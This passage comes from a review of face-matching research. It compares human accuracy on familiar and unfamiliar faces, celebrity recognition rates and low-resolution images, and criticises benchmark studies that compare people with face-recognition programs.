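The same problem affects the comparison between programs. In the strictest band, reviewers wrongly accepted about 29% of one program's mismatch pairs and about 17% of those from each of two others. Each figure depends on only three pairs, so one very close lookalike could account for much of the difference. The researchers suggest that some programs are better suited to human review, which may be true.

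The researchers compare their results with those from a revised Glasgow test (White, Guilbert, Varela and colleagues, 2022, *GFMT2*), which was made harder by varying head angle, expression and distance from the camera. People's d' on that test was between 1.64 and 1.75, so the strictest band in the 2026 study looks harder than the revised test and the least strict band slightly easier. The comparison is only rough if the GFMT2 figures are averages of individual values, because the 2026 study pooled everyone's answers, which tends to lower d'. For example, the overall rates of 92% and 12% on the original Glasgow test give a d' of 2.58, whereas Burton and colleagues report 2.91.

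### Low-resolution pictures

Police often have to compare a clear photograph with a poor surveillance image. Merino and colleagues imitated this with police mugshots of Black and White men. They kept one picture in each pair sharp, with about 100 pixels between the eyes, and shrank the other until it had only 5 to 30, then enlarged it for display. They also used a face recognition program, ArcFace, to pick match pairs that looked unusually different and mismatch pairs that looked unusually alike. One hundred students and university staff had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 320 pairs.

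| Pixels between the eyes | People, % correct | ArcFace, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2 | 96.9 |
| 20 | 63.5 | 98.4 |
| 15 | 58.3 | 100 |
| 10 | 50.7 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 26.6 |

Viewers may have done slightly better than guessing at 10 pixels, although the paper describes their accuracy as chance. They could answer "same", "different" or "Unsure", and the researchers counted "Unsure" answers and timeouts as wrong. Chance is 50% only if everyone has to choose between "same" and "different". If a tenth of the answers at 10 pixels were "Unsure", viewers were right on about 56% of the rest.

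"Unsure" answers also help explain why people scored below 50% at 5 pixels, but they cannot explain why ArcFace did, because the program always had to choose. It was wrong on most match pairs and most mismatch pairs, which is worse than chance. Merino and colleagues suggest that people did better than the program because they could use hair, ears and the outline of the head. This doesn't explain scores below chance, and without an explanation it is risky to conclude much from the 5-pixel results.

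### Why scores on strangers vary so much

The table lists the average or median scores of untrained people answering alone. For Edakoth and colleagues, it gives the score their reviewers would have had if half the pairs had been matches.

| Test | Time between photographs in a match pair | How researchers chose mismatch pairs | % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, full | About 15 minutes | Similar faces, from a sorting task | 89.9 |
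| Glasgow, short | About 15 minutes | Pairs that misled the most viewers | 81.3 |
| Edakoth and colleagues, least strict band | Different days | Programs' mistakes | 79 |
| Edakoth and colleagues, strictest band | Different days | Programs' mistakes at strict settings | 73 |
| Kent, short | At least three months | Similar faces, chosen by hand | 66 |
| Phillips and colleagues (2018), students | Up to an academic year | Errors by people and programs | About 63 |

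The evidence is clearest that the choice of pairs affects scores. The two Glasgow tests use the same collection of photographs, and the two bands in the 2026 study share their match pairs, yet the scores differ by six to nine points. The choice of match pairs matters too. Edakoth and colleagues used excellent photographs, but their reviewers accepted only 67% of the match pairs, probably because the researchers had picked the ones that the programs scored as least alike.

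Time between photographs almost certainly matters, but these tests do not isolate its effect, because the Kent pictures also differ from the Glasgow ones in pose and quality. Image quality has a large effect once pictures become very small. Merino and colleagues used different pairs at each size, so the small differences they found between sizes are unreliable, but the change of pairs hardly explains a fall from 66% to 51%.

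All three probably work by changing how alike the two pictures look. In *Understanding face matching*, viewers were much more likely to be wrong about mismatch pairs they rated as more alike (likeness and accuracy correlated at −0.79), and about match pairs that looked less alike. Months of ageing or a blurred image can make pictures of the same person look like different people, and a careful search for lookalikes can find people who are easily mistaken for each other.

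Subtracting a score on strangers from a score on celebrities does not show how much familiarity helps if the tests differ in other ways. The 2009 score of 97.53% on cropped news photographs is about 8 points above the Glasgow average and 32 above the Kent average, but it comes from a crowd judging different photographs and mostly easier mismatch pairs. Individual viewers in Knoche and Rigoll's 2023 study averaged 67.25% on hard pairs of public figures, only about one point above the Kent average.

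## How many celebrities people recognise

Familiarity could have raised scores on photographs of public figures, by an amount that depends partly on how many of them a typical viewer recognises. In published studies, this ranges from nearly all the celebrities in a set to about one in five, mostly because researchers chose the celebrities differently and counted different things as recognition.

### What counts as recognising a face

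Researchers have measured recognition by whether people feel they have seen a face before, how familiar they rate the person, whether they remember something about him, such as a film he was in, or whether they can name him.

A feeling of having seen a face is the hardest sign of recognition to check, though it is the easiest to report. In *Cognitive and Anatomical Underpinnings of the Conceptual Knowledge* (2013), 24 students were shown 148 famous faces and said they had seen 91% of them on average. Since every face was famous, a student who always said yes would have scored 100%. *A highly sensitive famous face recognition paradigm for prosopagnosia screening* (Bate, Portch and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem by mixing celebrities with an equal number of unknown people from an agency for film extras.

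After each yes-or-no answer in the 2013 study, the students saw the person's name and rated how familiar the person was to them from 1 to 7. Such ratings can distinguish a newsreader whom a viewer sees every evening from one she saw once, but researchers still have to decide which ratings count as knowing the person. Bate and colleagues used a five-point scale and treated 1 and 2 as unknown.

Viewers who found a face familiar also picked the person's occupation from 13 options, then typed the person's name or a fact unique to them, such as a film role.

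Asking for names is the strictest measure, because people often know who someone is but cannot think of the name. van den Elzen, Brehmer and colleagues (2023), in *Stimulus material selection for the Dutch famous faces test for older adults*, gave credit only for names, so a correct description such as "former president of the U.S." counted as wrong. *False Memories of Familiar Faces* (2025) used a more lenient measure. Its raters could say that they knew a face and could name the actor or a character, that they knew the face but could not name it, or that they had never seen it.

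For very famous people, it makes little difference how recognition is measured. Bate and colleagues tested 50 people without face recognition problems on the faces of 100 of the best-known people in Britain. Among the celebrities each viewer knew by name, viewers found 95% of the faces familiar, gave the right occupation for 92%, and gave a name or unique fact for 91%.

How recognition is measured matters more when the celebrities are less famous. *A normative study for photographs of celebrities in Spain* (Marful, Díez-Álamo and colleagues, 2018) found that students could name 46% of 118 celebrities and had the name on the tip of the tongue for another 10%. Counting only names misses at least that 10%, whom the students apparently recognised. The Dutch viewers named 19% of 1,720 faces, but picked the right name from several options 83% of the time. They could sometimes do that by guessing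 or by ruling out the other names, so the share of faces they knew is probably between 19% and 83%.

Some researchers show only a list of names and ask viewers which people they would recognise, but a viewer can know a name without knowing the face. *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition* (2025) describes an extreme case, a patient called PS who has prosopagnosia (a severe difficulty in recognising faces). PS scored 100% with celebrities' names and 36% with their faces. Seventeen young adults without the condition scored 97% with names and 94% with faces.

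### Small sets of chosen celebrities

In *An objective, sensitive and ecologically valid neural measure*, Zimmermann, Yan and Rossion (2019) recorded the brain's response to a familiar face in a rapid stream of strangers, so they needed faces that everyone would know. They picked the six French celebrities with the highest recognition rates from a larger set. All 16 participants, aged 18 to 24, recognised five of them, including Gérard Depardieu and Nicolas Sarkozy. Thirteen (81%) recognised the sixth, the actor Vincent Cassel. The other three stayed in the study, so participants evidently did not have to know every celebrity.

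The strangers were 15 British celebrities whom the participants were not expected to know, but participants said they knew 8.3% of these faces. Some of this may come from the experiment itself, because participants answered the questions about faces after watching the same people flash past many times. Only two participants recognised both the name and the face of a supposedly unknown Briton. The same exposure could have made participants more likely to say they knew the face of Cassel, whose name only 63% had recognised beforehand.

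*Not the norm* (Balas, Sandford and Ritchie, 2023) studied what makes a photograph a good likeness, using celebrities meant to be well known in either the United States or Britain but not in both. American participants recognised an average of 3.41 of seven American celebrities (49%), and British participants 5.30 of seven British ones (76%). "Recognised" here means that, before seeing any of the faces, participants ticked the celebrity's name on a list to show they would know that person from a picture. The researchers turned away anyone who ticked fewer than two names, so the averages for everyone who volunteered would be lower.

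Both figures are low for celebrities chosen because people knew them. The researchers had used a pilot survey, also based on names, to look for people known to more than 80% of respondents in their own country and no more than 10% in the other. Seven Britons met both criteria, and the researchers added the seven Americans who best fitted them. If the participants had been like the pilot group and every celebrity had met the 80% standard, the averages would have been above 5.6 out of seven. The British average came close to that, but the American average did not.

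The selection rule may explain much of why the American participants recognised fewer celebrities. The most famous Americans are famous in Britain too, so the rule excluded them and left celebrities with a more local following. The American participants were also all students aged 18 to 24, whereas the British ones were aged 18 to 67. The gap between 3.41 and 5.30 is therefore poor evidence that Americans know fewer celebrities.

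### Famous-faces tests

Psychologists use famous-faces tests mainly to diagnose prosopagnosia. Failing to recognise a celebrity the viewer has never heard of is not a symptom, so scores usually exclude celebrities whose names the viewer does not know. The scores therefore measure how well viewers recognise people they have heard of. To calculate what share of the whole list viewers recognise, researchers have to count the unknown celebrities too.

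Kolanović and Stantić (2026), in *Globally famous, locally recognized*, report both parts of the calculation. They gave Croatian viewers 55 faces from a test designed for American college students. The 111 Croatian students knew 41.6 of the names on average, and 110 older adults, with an average age of 47, knew 45.1. The students then identified 79% of the people they knew by name, and the older adults 75%:

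students: 0.79 × 41.6 ≈ 33 faces

older adults: 0.75 × 45.1 ≈ 34 faces

Both groups therefore identified about 60% of the list. Doing the same for the British test brings 91% down to about 80%, since viewers knew only about 88 of the 100 names. McCaffery, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Individual differences in face identity processing*, left no celebrities out of their figure, and found that students in Scotland could identify 70% of 40 by name or a unique description. (They had dropped two students with very low scores, which raised the 70% slightly.)

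Age can also affect the results. In a second British experiment with 166 people and 26 celebrities, Bate and colleagues found that people in their twenties did not know 5.8 of the names on average, compared with 3.4 for people in their thirties. Once the researchers removed those names, every age group found between 92% and 95% of the remaining faces familiar. In *Normative data of the Italian Famous Face Test*, Ventura, Caffò and colleagues (2024) tested 436 people in Italy on 50 celebrities, about half of them Italian. Viewers over 25 identified 81% of the people they knew by name, compared with 74% for younger viewers.

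### Longer lists

Recognition rates are lowest in studies that use the longest lists of celebrities. In *How many faces do people know?*, Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) asked 12 members of their laboratory group to write down every public figure whose face they knew. After three months they had 3,441 names. Twenty-five students then saw two photographs of each person, in separate sessions, and said whether they recognised the face.

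The students said yes to an average of 1,145 faces in one session and 1,211 in the other, about a third of the list each time. But they said yes to both photographs for only 775 people, or 23%. They recognised 1,581 people, or 46%, in at least one photograph. The researchers counted a person as recognised only if the student said yes to both photographs, because someone who knows a face should recognise it in different pictures. A yes to only one photograph could be a mistake, though the other photograph might also have been a poor likeness.

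The Dutch researchers started with 4,574 names, mostly from Wikipedia's yearly news overviews and lists of prizewinners between 1940 and 2020. They removed every name that fewer than 30% of a group of older adults knew, which was more than half of the list. They then removed the people for whom they could not find a suitable photograph. Viewers aged 60 and over still named only 19% of the remaining 1,720 faces on average. No viewer could name 406 of the faces, and only one face was named by every viewer.

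The table shows the share of each whole set that viewers recognised. For the British and Croatian tests, it includes the celebrities whose names viewers did not know.

| Source | Celebrities and how researchers chose them | What counted | % recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 6, the best recognised of a larger set | "I know this person" | 97 |
| Bate and colleagues | 100, from a survey of the best-known people in Britain | Name or unique fact | about 80 |
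| McCaffery and colleagues, students | 40 known in Britain | Name or unique description | 70 |
| Kolanović and Stantić | 55, from an American test | Name or unique fact | about 60 |
| Marful and colleagues | 118 whom Spanish students often listed | Name | 46 |
| Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton | 3,441 whom 12 colleagues listed | Yes to both photographs | 23 |
| van den Elzen and colleagues | 1,720, from public records, then screened by name | Name | 19 |

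Part of the decline is due to scoring, because the three lowest figures count only faces that people named or said yes to twice. The choice of celebrities also matters. When the Dutch researchers cut their list to 220 faces, mostly by dropping those that few people could name, the average naming rate rose from 19% to 52%.

### How many faces one person knows

Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton combined the students' answers with a memory test. In an hour, the students listed an average of 362 people they knew personally, such as relatives, neighbours and shop staff. In another hour, they listed an average of 290 famous people. They were still adding names at the end of each hour, but more and more slowly, so the researchers extended the trend to the point where no new names would be added. This gave an estimated 549 personal acquaintances and 395 famous people, or 944 in total.

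People also recognise many faces they do not think of when making a list. The students recognised 4.62 famous people in the photographs for every one of them they had listed. Multiplying the totals by this ratio gives an average of 4,240 known faces, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000. (Multiplying 944 by 4.62 gives 4,361, so they presumably averaged each student's own estimate.) Individual estimates ranged from about 1,000 to nearly 9,000.

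The estimate is accurate only to the nearest few thousand. It assumes that the ratio for famous people also holds for acquaintances, whom the researchers could not test with photographs. Counting people recognised in either photograph would raise the average to about 6,000.

### Why every viewer gets a different mixture

A large collection of public figures is more like the long lists than the small sets. The 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild were included because they appeared in news photographs, not for being widely known. By the ratio above, an average student in the 2018 study would have known about 1,800 famous faces (395 × 4.62). Even if all of those faces were in the collection, the student would recognise less than a third of the people in it. The student might recognise the people in a larger share of the match pairs, because these pairs draw more heavily on people with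 many photographs.

Viewers differ widely in which faces they know and how many. One Croatian student knew 11 of the 55 names and at least one other knew all 55. In each session of the 2018 study, the number of faces recognised ranged from about 400 to 2,000. Which people are famous also depends on the country. Marful and colleagues point out that only 2% of the 696 celebrities on an earlier British list appeared on a French one. That figure is low partly because the French list had only 105 people, but the roughly 14 shared names are still only 13% of the French list.

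If a computer picks the people in a matching test at random from a collection, a viewer who recognises 30% of the collection will know the person in 30% of match pairs. In mismatch pairs, she will know both people 9% of the time, one of them 42% of the time and neither 49% of the time. A viewer who recognises 60% of the collection will know the person in 60% of match pairs, and will know neither person in 16% of mismatch pairs.

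## Matching faces one knows and faces one does not: laboratory comparisons

Psychologists have used laboratory experiments to separate the effect of familiarity from differences between the photographs. Some showed the same photographs to people who knew the faces and people who didn't, while others asked each viewer which faces they knew and then sorted the pairs by familiarity. In most of these experiments, people matched known faces more accurately than unknown ones, by about 4 to 16 percentage points.

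### Faces reflected in eyes

Jenkins and Kerr (2013), in *Identifiable Images of Bystanders Extracted from Corneal Reflections*, tested whether people could identify a bystander from the reflection in someone else's eye. They photographed eight students with a 39-megapixel camera while other people stood nearby, then enlarged the reflections into portraits in which a bystander's face covered only 322 pixels on average. They paired each portrait with a clear university enrolment photograph taken about 14 months earlier. The eight match pairs showed the same student twice, and the eight mismatch pairs showed a student and the most similar-looking person in a year group of 108.

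Sixteen classmates of the people pictured got 84% of the pairs right, and 16 students from other departments got 71%. After the test, each viewer pointed out the faces they had known beforehand. The researchers then dropped the few faces that were unfamiliar to a classmate or familiar to a student from another department.

Both groups saw the same pictures, so the pictures cannot explain the 13-point gap. But there were so few viewers that the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 to 21 points. (The paper gives the standard deviation of the classmates' scores as 2.1 points, but its test statistic implies about 12, so the 2.1 is presumably a misprint.) The classmates may also have been better at the task for some reason other than knowing the faces, such as more experience of psychology experiments. Testing both groups on faces that neither knew would have shown whether they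 were.

*More than a sum of parts* describes a similar experiment with poor-quality security-camera images. Viewers who personally knew the people shown were about 90% accurate, and viewers who did not were significantly less accurate on the same images.

### British and Australian celebrities

Ritchie, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Viewers base estimates of face matching accuracy on their own familiarity*, dealt with the problem of unequal groups by having people in Britain and Australia judge celebrities from both countries. They chose 16 minor British celebrities and 16 minor Australian ones, each likely to be known in only one of the two countries. Thirty people at a British university and 30 at an Australian one judged 32 pairs of faces in a printed booklet, one pair for each celebrity. In half of the pairs, the celebrity appeared beside a stranger who fitted the same verbal description.

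The table shows each group's average d'.

| Viewers | British celebrities | Australian celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| British | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| Australian | 1.15 | 2.32 |

Each group was much better at matching its own country's celebrities. The British viewers' lead on their own celebrities was 0.80, and the Australians' lead on theirs was 1.17. If one set of photographs was easier than the other, this would raise one lead and lower the other by the same amount, so averaging the two cancels it:

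(0.80 + 1.17) / 2 ≈ 0.99

Each lead compares a group with itself, so any difference in skill or effort between the groups also cancels out. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.76 to 1.21, allowing for differences between viewers but not between celebrities. For a viewer with no bias, the four d' values correspond to about 86% and 75% correct for the British viewers, and 88% and 72% for the Australians.

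Testing people from different countries on the same celebrities also avoids the main weakness of the MegaFace comparison, in which a few hard-to-match faces in one group could have shifted the result. A celebrity who is hard to match lowers the scores of both the people who know him and the people who don't. Researchers still need a fair number of celebrities, because familiarity may help more with some faces than with others.

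As in the MegaFace study, the gap between two sets of celebrities probably understates the effect of knowing a face. When the researchers checked afterwards, the British viewers knew about 13 of the 16 British celebrities and one of the Australians, and the Australian viewers knew 13 of their own and two of the British. The share of faces known differed by about 72 percentage points between the two sets. Dividing the d' gap of 0.99 by 0.72 gives about 1.4, but this correction is rough because d' does not average so simply.

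Ritchie and colleagues also repeated the analysis after excluding, for each viewer, the celebrities whom that viewer unexpectedly recognised or failed to recognise. The same differences were statistically significant, but the paper does not report how large they were in this analysis. The researchers preferred the comparison by country because people sometimes claim to recognise someone they do not know, which can make the recognition check wrong.

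Comparing viewers from the two countries does not rule out two other explanations. Viewers might be more used to the general look of people in their own country, or they might have seen some of the celebrity photographs before. A British viewer who remembers two pictures of a newsreader from a magazine can match them that way, while an Australian is unlikely to have seen either.

A further experiment in the same paper makes the first explanation unlikely but is weaker evidence against the second. It used photographs of 16 staff members from the University of Aberdeen and 16 from the University of Glasgow. Twenty people at each university matched the faces from their own university more accurately, although there is no obvious reason why staff in two Scottish cities should differ in general appearance. Twenty people at the University of Kent, more than 500 miles away, did equally well on both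 sets, which suggests that the sets were equally hard for strangers. Some of the photographs came from university web pages, so a few viewers may have seen them before. Nobody outside the research group had seen the eye reflections.

Ritchie and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared how well 18 younger and 18 older people in Britain matched the faces of celebrities from each generation. Their result is a little harder to interpret, because people may also be better at matching faces of their own age.

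### How easy people think a pair is

These experiments mainly tested whether people realise how much familiarity helps them. After judging each pair, viewers estimated how many out of 100 other people would get it right. They mostly gave higher estimates for faces they knew, even when the other people were unlikely to know them.

In the first experiment, viewers who were asked about "passport controllers" showed the bias, but those asked about "students in Germany" did not. The first group may have assumed that the controllers came from their own country and would know the same celebrities. The researchers therefore asked 20 new British viewers about either passport controllers in Germany or students in Germany, and both groups showed the bias. It is unclear why the estimates for students in Germany changed. Among the university viewers, the bias was clear in Aberdeen and just short of statistical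 significance in Glasgow.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that this is one reason photo ID remains so widely trusted. People easily match the faces of friends and celebrities every day, and conclude that matching faces is easy. The same bias could mislead a researcher who judges a test's difficulty by looking through pairs of people she knows.

### Sorting the pairs for each viewer

When viewers differ in whom they know, researchers can treat the same pair as known for one viewer and unknown for another. *Avatars with faces of real people* reports an experiment that did this. In it, 20 current and former members of a psychology department compared photographs with computer-animated figures, each made from a three-dimensional scan of a real person's head. Over a video call, they judged 40 pairs that showed the same person and 40 that showed two different people. They then went through the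 names of all 120 people and indicated whose appearance they knew. On average, they knew about a third of them.

| Measure | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Match pairs, % correct | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| Mismatch pairs, % correct | 90.8 | 84.2 |
| d' | 3.14 | 2.81 |
| c | −0.18 | −0.34 |

Overall, viewers were right on 94.7% of known pairs and 90.5% of unknown pairs, a gap of 4.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6 to 7.8). The negative values of c show that viewers tended to answer "same", especially with people they didn't know.

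The match pairs left almost no room for familiarity to help. Viewers correctly accepted 96.9% of them when they did not know the person, so perfect scores on known faces would have raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The researchers had scanned each head only minutes after photographing it, which made the two images look very similar. Using d' does not remove the problem, because a typical viewer knew the person in only about 15 of the 40 match pairs. With the researchers' correction for perfect scores, the highest possible d' was about 3.8 for known pairs and 4.1 for unknown ones.

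The mismatch pairs had more room for improvement, but the researchers counted a pair as known even if the viewer knew only one of the two people. If the people a viewer knew were scattered at random through the pairs, she would have known both in only about a fifth of these "known" mismatch pairs. Knowing one person helps her judge whether the other picture could be him, but knowing both should help more, because she can simply recognise two different people. The published results do not separate the two cases. Ritchie and colleagues paired each celebrity with a stranger, so viewers knew at most one person in their mismatch pairs. Jenkins and Kerr avoided this limitation by using classmates for both faces.

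Sorting pairs by whom each viewer knows also means that the known and unknown pairs show different pictures. This matters less when viewers know different people, because many pairs are then known to some viewers and unknown to others. But almost everyone in a department may know its head, while hardly anyone knows a recent visitor. If the head's pictures are easy to match, familiarity will seem to help more than it does. Researchers can correct for this by estimating each pair's difficulty separately, as long as some viewers know the people in each pair and others don't.

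### Degrees of familiarity

Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, made a deliberately hard test using pictures only 30 pixels wide and 45 high of 30 celebrities. Each celebrity appeared in one match pair and in one mismatch pair with a professional lookalike, making 60 pairs. Viewers then rated their familiarity with each celebrity from 1 to 10.

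Thirty students scored 73% on celebrities they had rated 8 to 10 for familiarity and 67% on the rest. Four police super-recognisers scored 93% and 80% respectively. The lower-rated group included celebrities rated 6 or 7, who were still fairly familiar, so the students' 6-point gap does not compare known faces with unknown ones. Lookalikes may also reduce the benefit of knowing a celebrity, because they make their living by resembling the person the viewer remembers.

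The students gave high ratings to 37% of the celebrities, and the super-recognisers to 70%. Students who gave more high ratings also tended to be more accurate on the celebrities they had rated highly (a correlation of 0.39). People who know many celebrities may therefore be better at matching faces in general. If so, comparing people who know many of the faces in a test with people who know few would exaggerate the effect of familiarity. Comparing each viewer's accuracy on known and unknown pairs avoids this problem.

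Rouse, Ramanan and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage*, measured familiarity by testing knowledge instead of asking for ratings. They mainly studied patients with brain damage, but they also tested 14 healthy people with an average age of 64. On each of 44 trials, viewers saw one face above two others and chose which of the two showed the same person as the top one. Half the trials used famous faces, and the healthy viewers were faster and significantly more accurate on these.

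In separate tests, viewers picked each famous person's name and profession from four options. The healthy viewers matched famous people faster when they had got both right than when they had missed one or both. All these faces were famous, so general differences between photographs of celebrities and strangers cannot explain the result. However, the best-known celebrities may still have had pictures that were easier to match.

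Not every experiment has found a clear advantage for familiar faces. In *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition*, healthy viewers matched famous faces no more accurately than non-famous ones. They were slightly faster with the famous faces, but that difference could be due to chance. The patient PS, who recognised none of the celebrities, was slightly more accurate and faster with the non-famous faces. The researchers suggest that the non-famous pictures may have been easier to match. If so, this could have hidden an advantage for famous faces in the healthy viewers. PS's results provide a check on the difficulty of the pictures, much as the Kent viewers' results did in the experiment with university staff.

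### The same viewers on celebrities and strangers

Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, tested the same participants on celebrities and on strangers but used different photographs for each. The celebrity test had only 12 pairs, one per celebrity, because it was hard to find well-known people photographed in both sunglasses and a face mask. In a third of the pairs one face wore a mask, in another third one wore sunglasses, and in the rest neither face was covered. The test with strangers had 60 pairs in the same proportions.

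The 102 ordinary viewers recruited online scored 89.5% on the celebrities. On strangers they scored 81.5% with uncovered faces, 78.5% with sunglasses and 73.7% with masks, an average of 77.9%. They knew nine of the 12 celebrities on average, and the researchers left the other three in the score. If viewers did as well on unknown celebrities as on strangers, their accuracy on the celebrities they knew would have been about 93%:

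(89.5 − 0.25 × 77.9) / 0.75 ≈ 93

The true figure could be higher or lower, because the two tests may have differed in difficulty. The researchers collected both sets of pictures in the same way, which should have kept them fairly similar, but they had no group like the Kent viewers to check this.

Masks also lowered accuracy less for celebrities (3.5 percentage points) than for strangers (about 7.5), averaged over all 306 people in the study, a third of whom were super-recognisers. This would be expected if people can recognise someone they know from the eyes and forehead. But accuracy on unmasked celebrities was already near the maximum, at 93.7%, and each person judged only four pairs of each kind.

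The next table lists the main comparisons. The figures for British and Australian viewers are converted from d', and the last column shows how many fewer errors people made on known faces.

| Comparison | Known, % correct | Unknown, % correct | Gap, in points | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye reflections | 84 | 71 | 13 | 45% |
| Minor celebrities, British viewers | 86 | 75 | 11 | 43% |
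| Minor celebrities, Australian viewers | 88 | 72 | 16 | 56% |
| Animated figures and photographs | 94.7 | 90.5 | 4.2 | 44% |
| Celebrities and strangers, some with covered faces | 89.5 | 77.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| Coarse pictures and lookalikes, students | 73 | 67 | 6 | 18% |

People made roughly half as many errors on known faces as on unknown ones in every row except the last, which compares very familiar celebrities with less familiar ones. The gap in percentage points is small for the animated figures largely because viewers made few errors even on people they didn't know. The similar ratios may be partly luck, since several of the samples are small and the studies define "known" differently. Still, they suggest that a percentage-point gap from one test should not be applied to an easier or harder one.

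### Why knowing a face helps

A single photograph doesn't show which parts of a person's appearance are permanent. Cheeks may look hollow because of the shape of the bones or because of a lamp overhead, and a nose may look broad because the camera was too close. Someone comparing two photographs of a stranger has to guess from experience of faces in general how much that person's appearance can change.

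A viewer who knows a person has seen that person's face from different angles, in different light and perhaps at different ages, so she knows which differences are normal for it. She can therefore accept two pictures of it that look quite different, and reject a similar face that differs in a way the familiar one never does.

Searston and Carragher describe this account and mention a supporting computer model by Kramer and others. The model used statistical descriptions of how each person's photographs varied. Familiarity helped the model because it extracted what was consistent across different pictures of the same person, rather than relying on any single picture.

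Experiments on learning new faces also fit this account. According to *Unfamiliar face matching ability predicts the slope of face learning*, viewers were better at telling a new person from others after seeing three pictures of that person than after seeing one. Seeing nine pictures rather than six helped only viewers who were average or good at matching unfamiliar faces. Familiarity therefore grows gradually, and some people gain more than others from seeing the same number of pictures.

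*Understanding face identification through within-person variability in appearance*, a research overview, describes an experiment in which several photographs of a stranger improved matching only if viewers were told that they all showed one person. Viewers who think the photographs show different people cannot learn from them how one face varies.

Knowing facts about a person does not seem to be necessary for getting better at matching their face. In *No semantic information is necessary to evoke general neural signatures*, viewers sorted photographs of strangers by identity, without learning anything else about them. An hour and a half later, they matched photographs of those people faster and more accurately than photographs of people they had not sorted.

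Knowing facts about a person may still help viewers match that person's face. Rouse and colleagues suggest that such knowledge feeds back into how people see the face. They tested 16 patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys general knowledge, including knowledge of famous people. The patients still matched famous faces more accurately than strangers' faces, but their speed advantage for famous faces was smaller than healthy viewers' and not statistically significant. Perhaps years of seeing the famous faces still helped after the patients had lost most of the facts. But the pictures of famous people may also have been easier to match, which would have helped every group.

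What people learn about a face may depend on seeing it in its usual arrangement. Searston and Carragher showed viewers four small circles, each revealing a different quarter of a face. Three came from one photograph and the fourth from another, so viewers could not compare the same feature in both. Viewers were more accurate with famous people than with strangers when the circles were in their normal places. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled three of the circles, and it reversed when they turned the whole arrangement upside down.

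In Rouse and colleagues' study, by contrast, healthy viewers kept their advantage with famous faces when the faces were upside down. They saw whole faces, which may still be recognisable upside down even if four fragments are not.

### Do people match strangers' faces as mere pictures?

The account above treats familiarity as extra information about a face. Megreya and Burton proposed in 2006 that people match unfamiliar faces differently from familiar ones, comparing the two pictures much as they might compare any other patterns. They summed this up by saying that unfamiliar faces "are not faces". If they are right, skill at matching familiar faces is a poor guide to skill at matching unfamiliar ones, and vice versa.

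Tree, Jones and Kramer (2025), in *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks*, set out the evidence. People are much worse at recognising upside-down faces, and many psychologists believe that this is because the usual way of perceiving a face as a whole no longer works. Megreya and Burton reasoned that if people match upright strangers without that process, those who are good at it should also be good with upside-down faces. The correlations across viewers supported this:

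| Task compared with matching upright strangers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Matching upside-down strangers, three experiments | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Deciding whether an upright face is familiar | 0.01 |
| Deciding whether an upside-down face is familiar | 0.61 |
| Matching newly learned faces, upright | 0.28 |
| Matching newly learned faces, upside down | 0.57 |

The correlation of 0.01 is the most striking, but it is between scores on two different tasks, deciding whether a face is familiar and matching two pictures. When viewers matched newly learned upright faces, the correlation was 0.28, which was not statistically significant but is less clearly zero. Ceiling scores can also produce low correlations, because if nearly everyone does well on familiar faces, the small differences between viewers are mostly chance and cannot correlate strongly with other scores.

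Other evidence suggests that recognising famous and unfamiliar faces draws on some shared ability. Yovel, Wilmer and Duchaine (2014), in *What can individual differences reveal about face processing?*, note that scores on the two kinds of face correlate in memory tests, and that most people with prosopagnosia have trouble with both. In Noyes and colleagues' study, accuracy on celebrities and on strangers correlated at 0.40. Including a large group of super-recognisers probably raised that figure, but using only 12 celebrity pairs probably lowered it.

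*A neural marker of the human face identity familiarity effect* calls the idea that people match strangers from simple image cues "unsubstantiated". Turning two faces upside down, or reversing light and dark as in a photographic negative, preserves the differences between the pictures. Someone merely comparing patterns should therefore do about as well as before, but people become much worse at telling strangers apart. Matching strangers also involves brain areas that respond particularly to faces. These are strong objections to the view that people use only simple image cues, but they don't settle whether people process known and unknown faces in exactly the same way.

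Tree and colleagues mostly agree with Megreya and Burton. They reanalysed the scores of 133 people who had matched strangers' faces in three kinds of task, with the faces either upright or upside down. Within each task, the correlation between upright and upside-down accuracy was between 0.38 and 0.63. The correlation was at least as high, between 0.46 and 0.72, when people matched facial expressions instead of identities. Scores from different kinds of task were less closely related. The researchers take this as a sign that people use different tricks, such as comparing hairlines, for different tests.

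This result replicates the link between how well people match strangers' faces upright and upside down, but suggests a simpler reason for it. People who are careful or quick to learn a particular task will tend to do well on it whichever way up the faces are. To show that strangers' faces are special, researchers would need to find a much weaker link for familiar faces in the same task. The 133 people saw only strangers' faces, and Tree and colleagues call for more experiments with familiar ones.

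## Why the benchmark studies do not settle the effect of familiarity

Since 2009, researchers have repeatedly tested people on photographs of public figures from collections built for face-recognition software. They have not reported separate scores for the faces each viewer knew and the faces that viewer didn't know. Without those separate scores, an overall score is compatible with almost any effect of familiarity.

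Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, came closest to a suitable design, although they were studying bias. They took celebrities from Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA, another collection of celebrity photographs, and asked 545 US residents to judge 72 pairs each. The two people in a mismatch pair had the same gender and skin type. The researchers removed pairs that viewers could solve from the background or clothes, such as two pictures with the same sports jersey. Participants averaged 78.9%, compared with about 94% for programs the researchers had trained. The researchers analysed the scores by participants' self-reported age range, gender and skin type, but not by which celebrities each participant knew.

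Among the benchmark studies, only the early version of *MegaFace* (Miller, Brossard and colleagues, 2015), which included a test of people, varied how famous the faces were. Miller and colleagues did this because they thought familiarity might bias human scores.

| Test | Faces | Viewers | Each viewer's familiarity with the faces | Mismatch pairs | Scoring | Conclusion about familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
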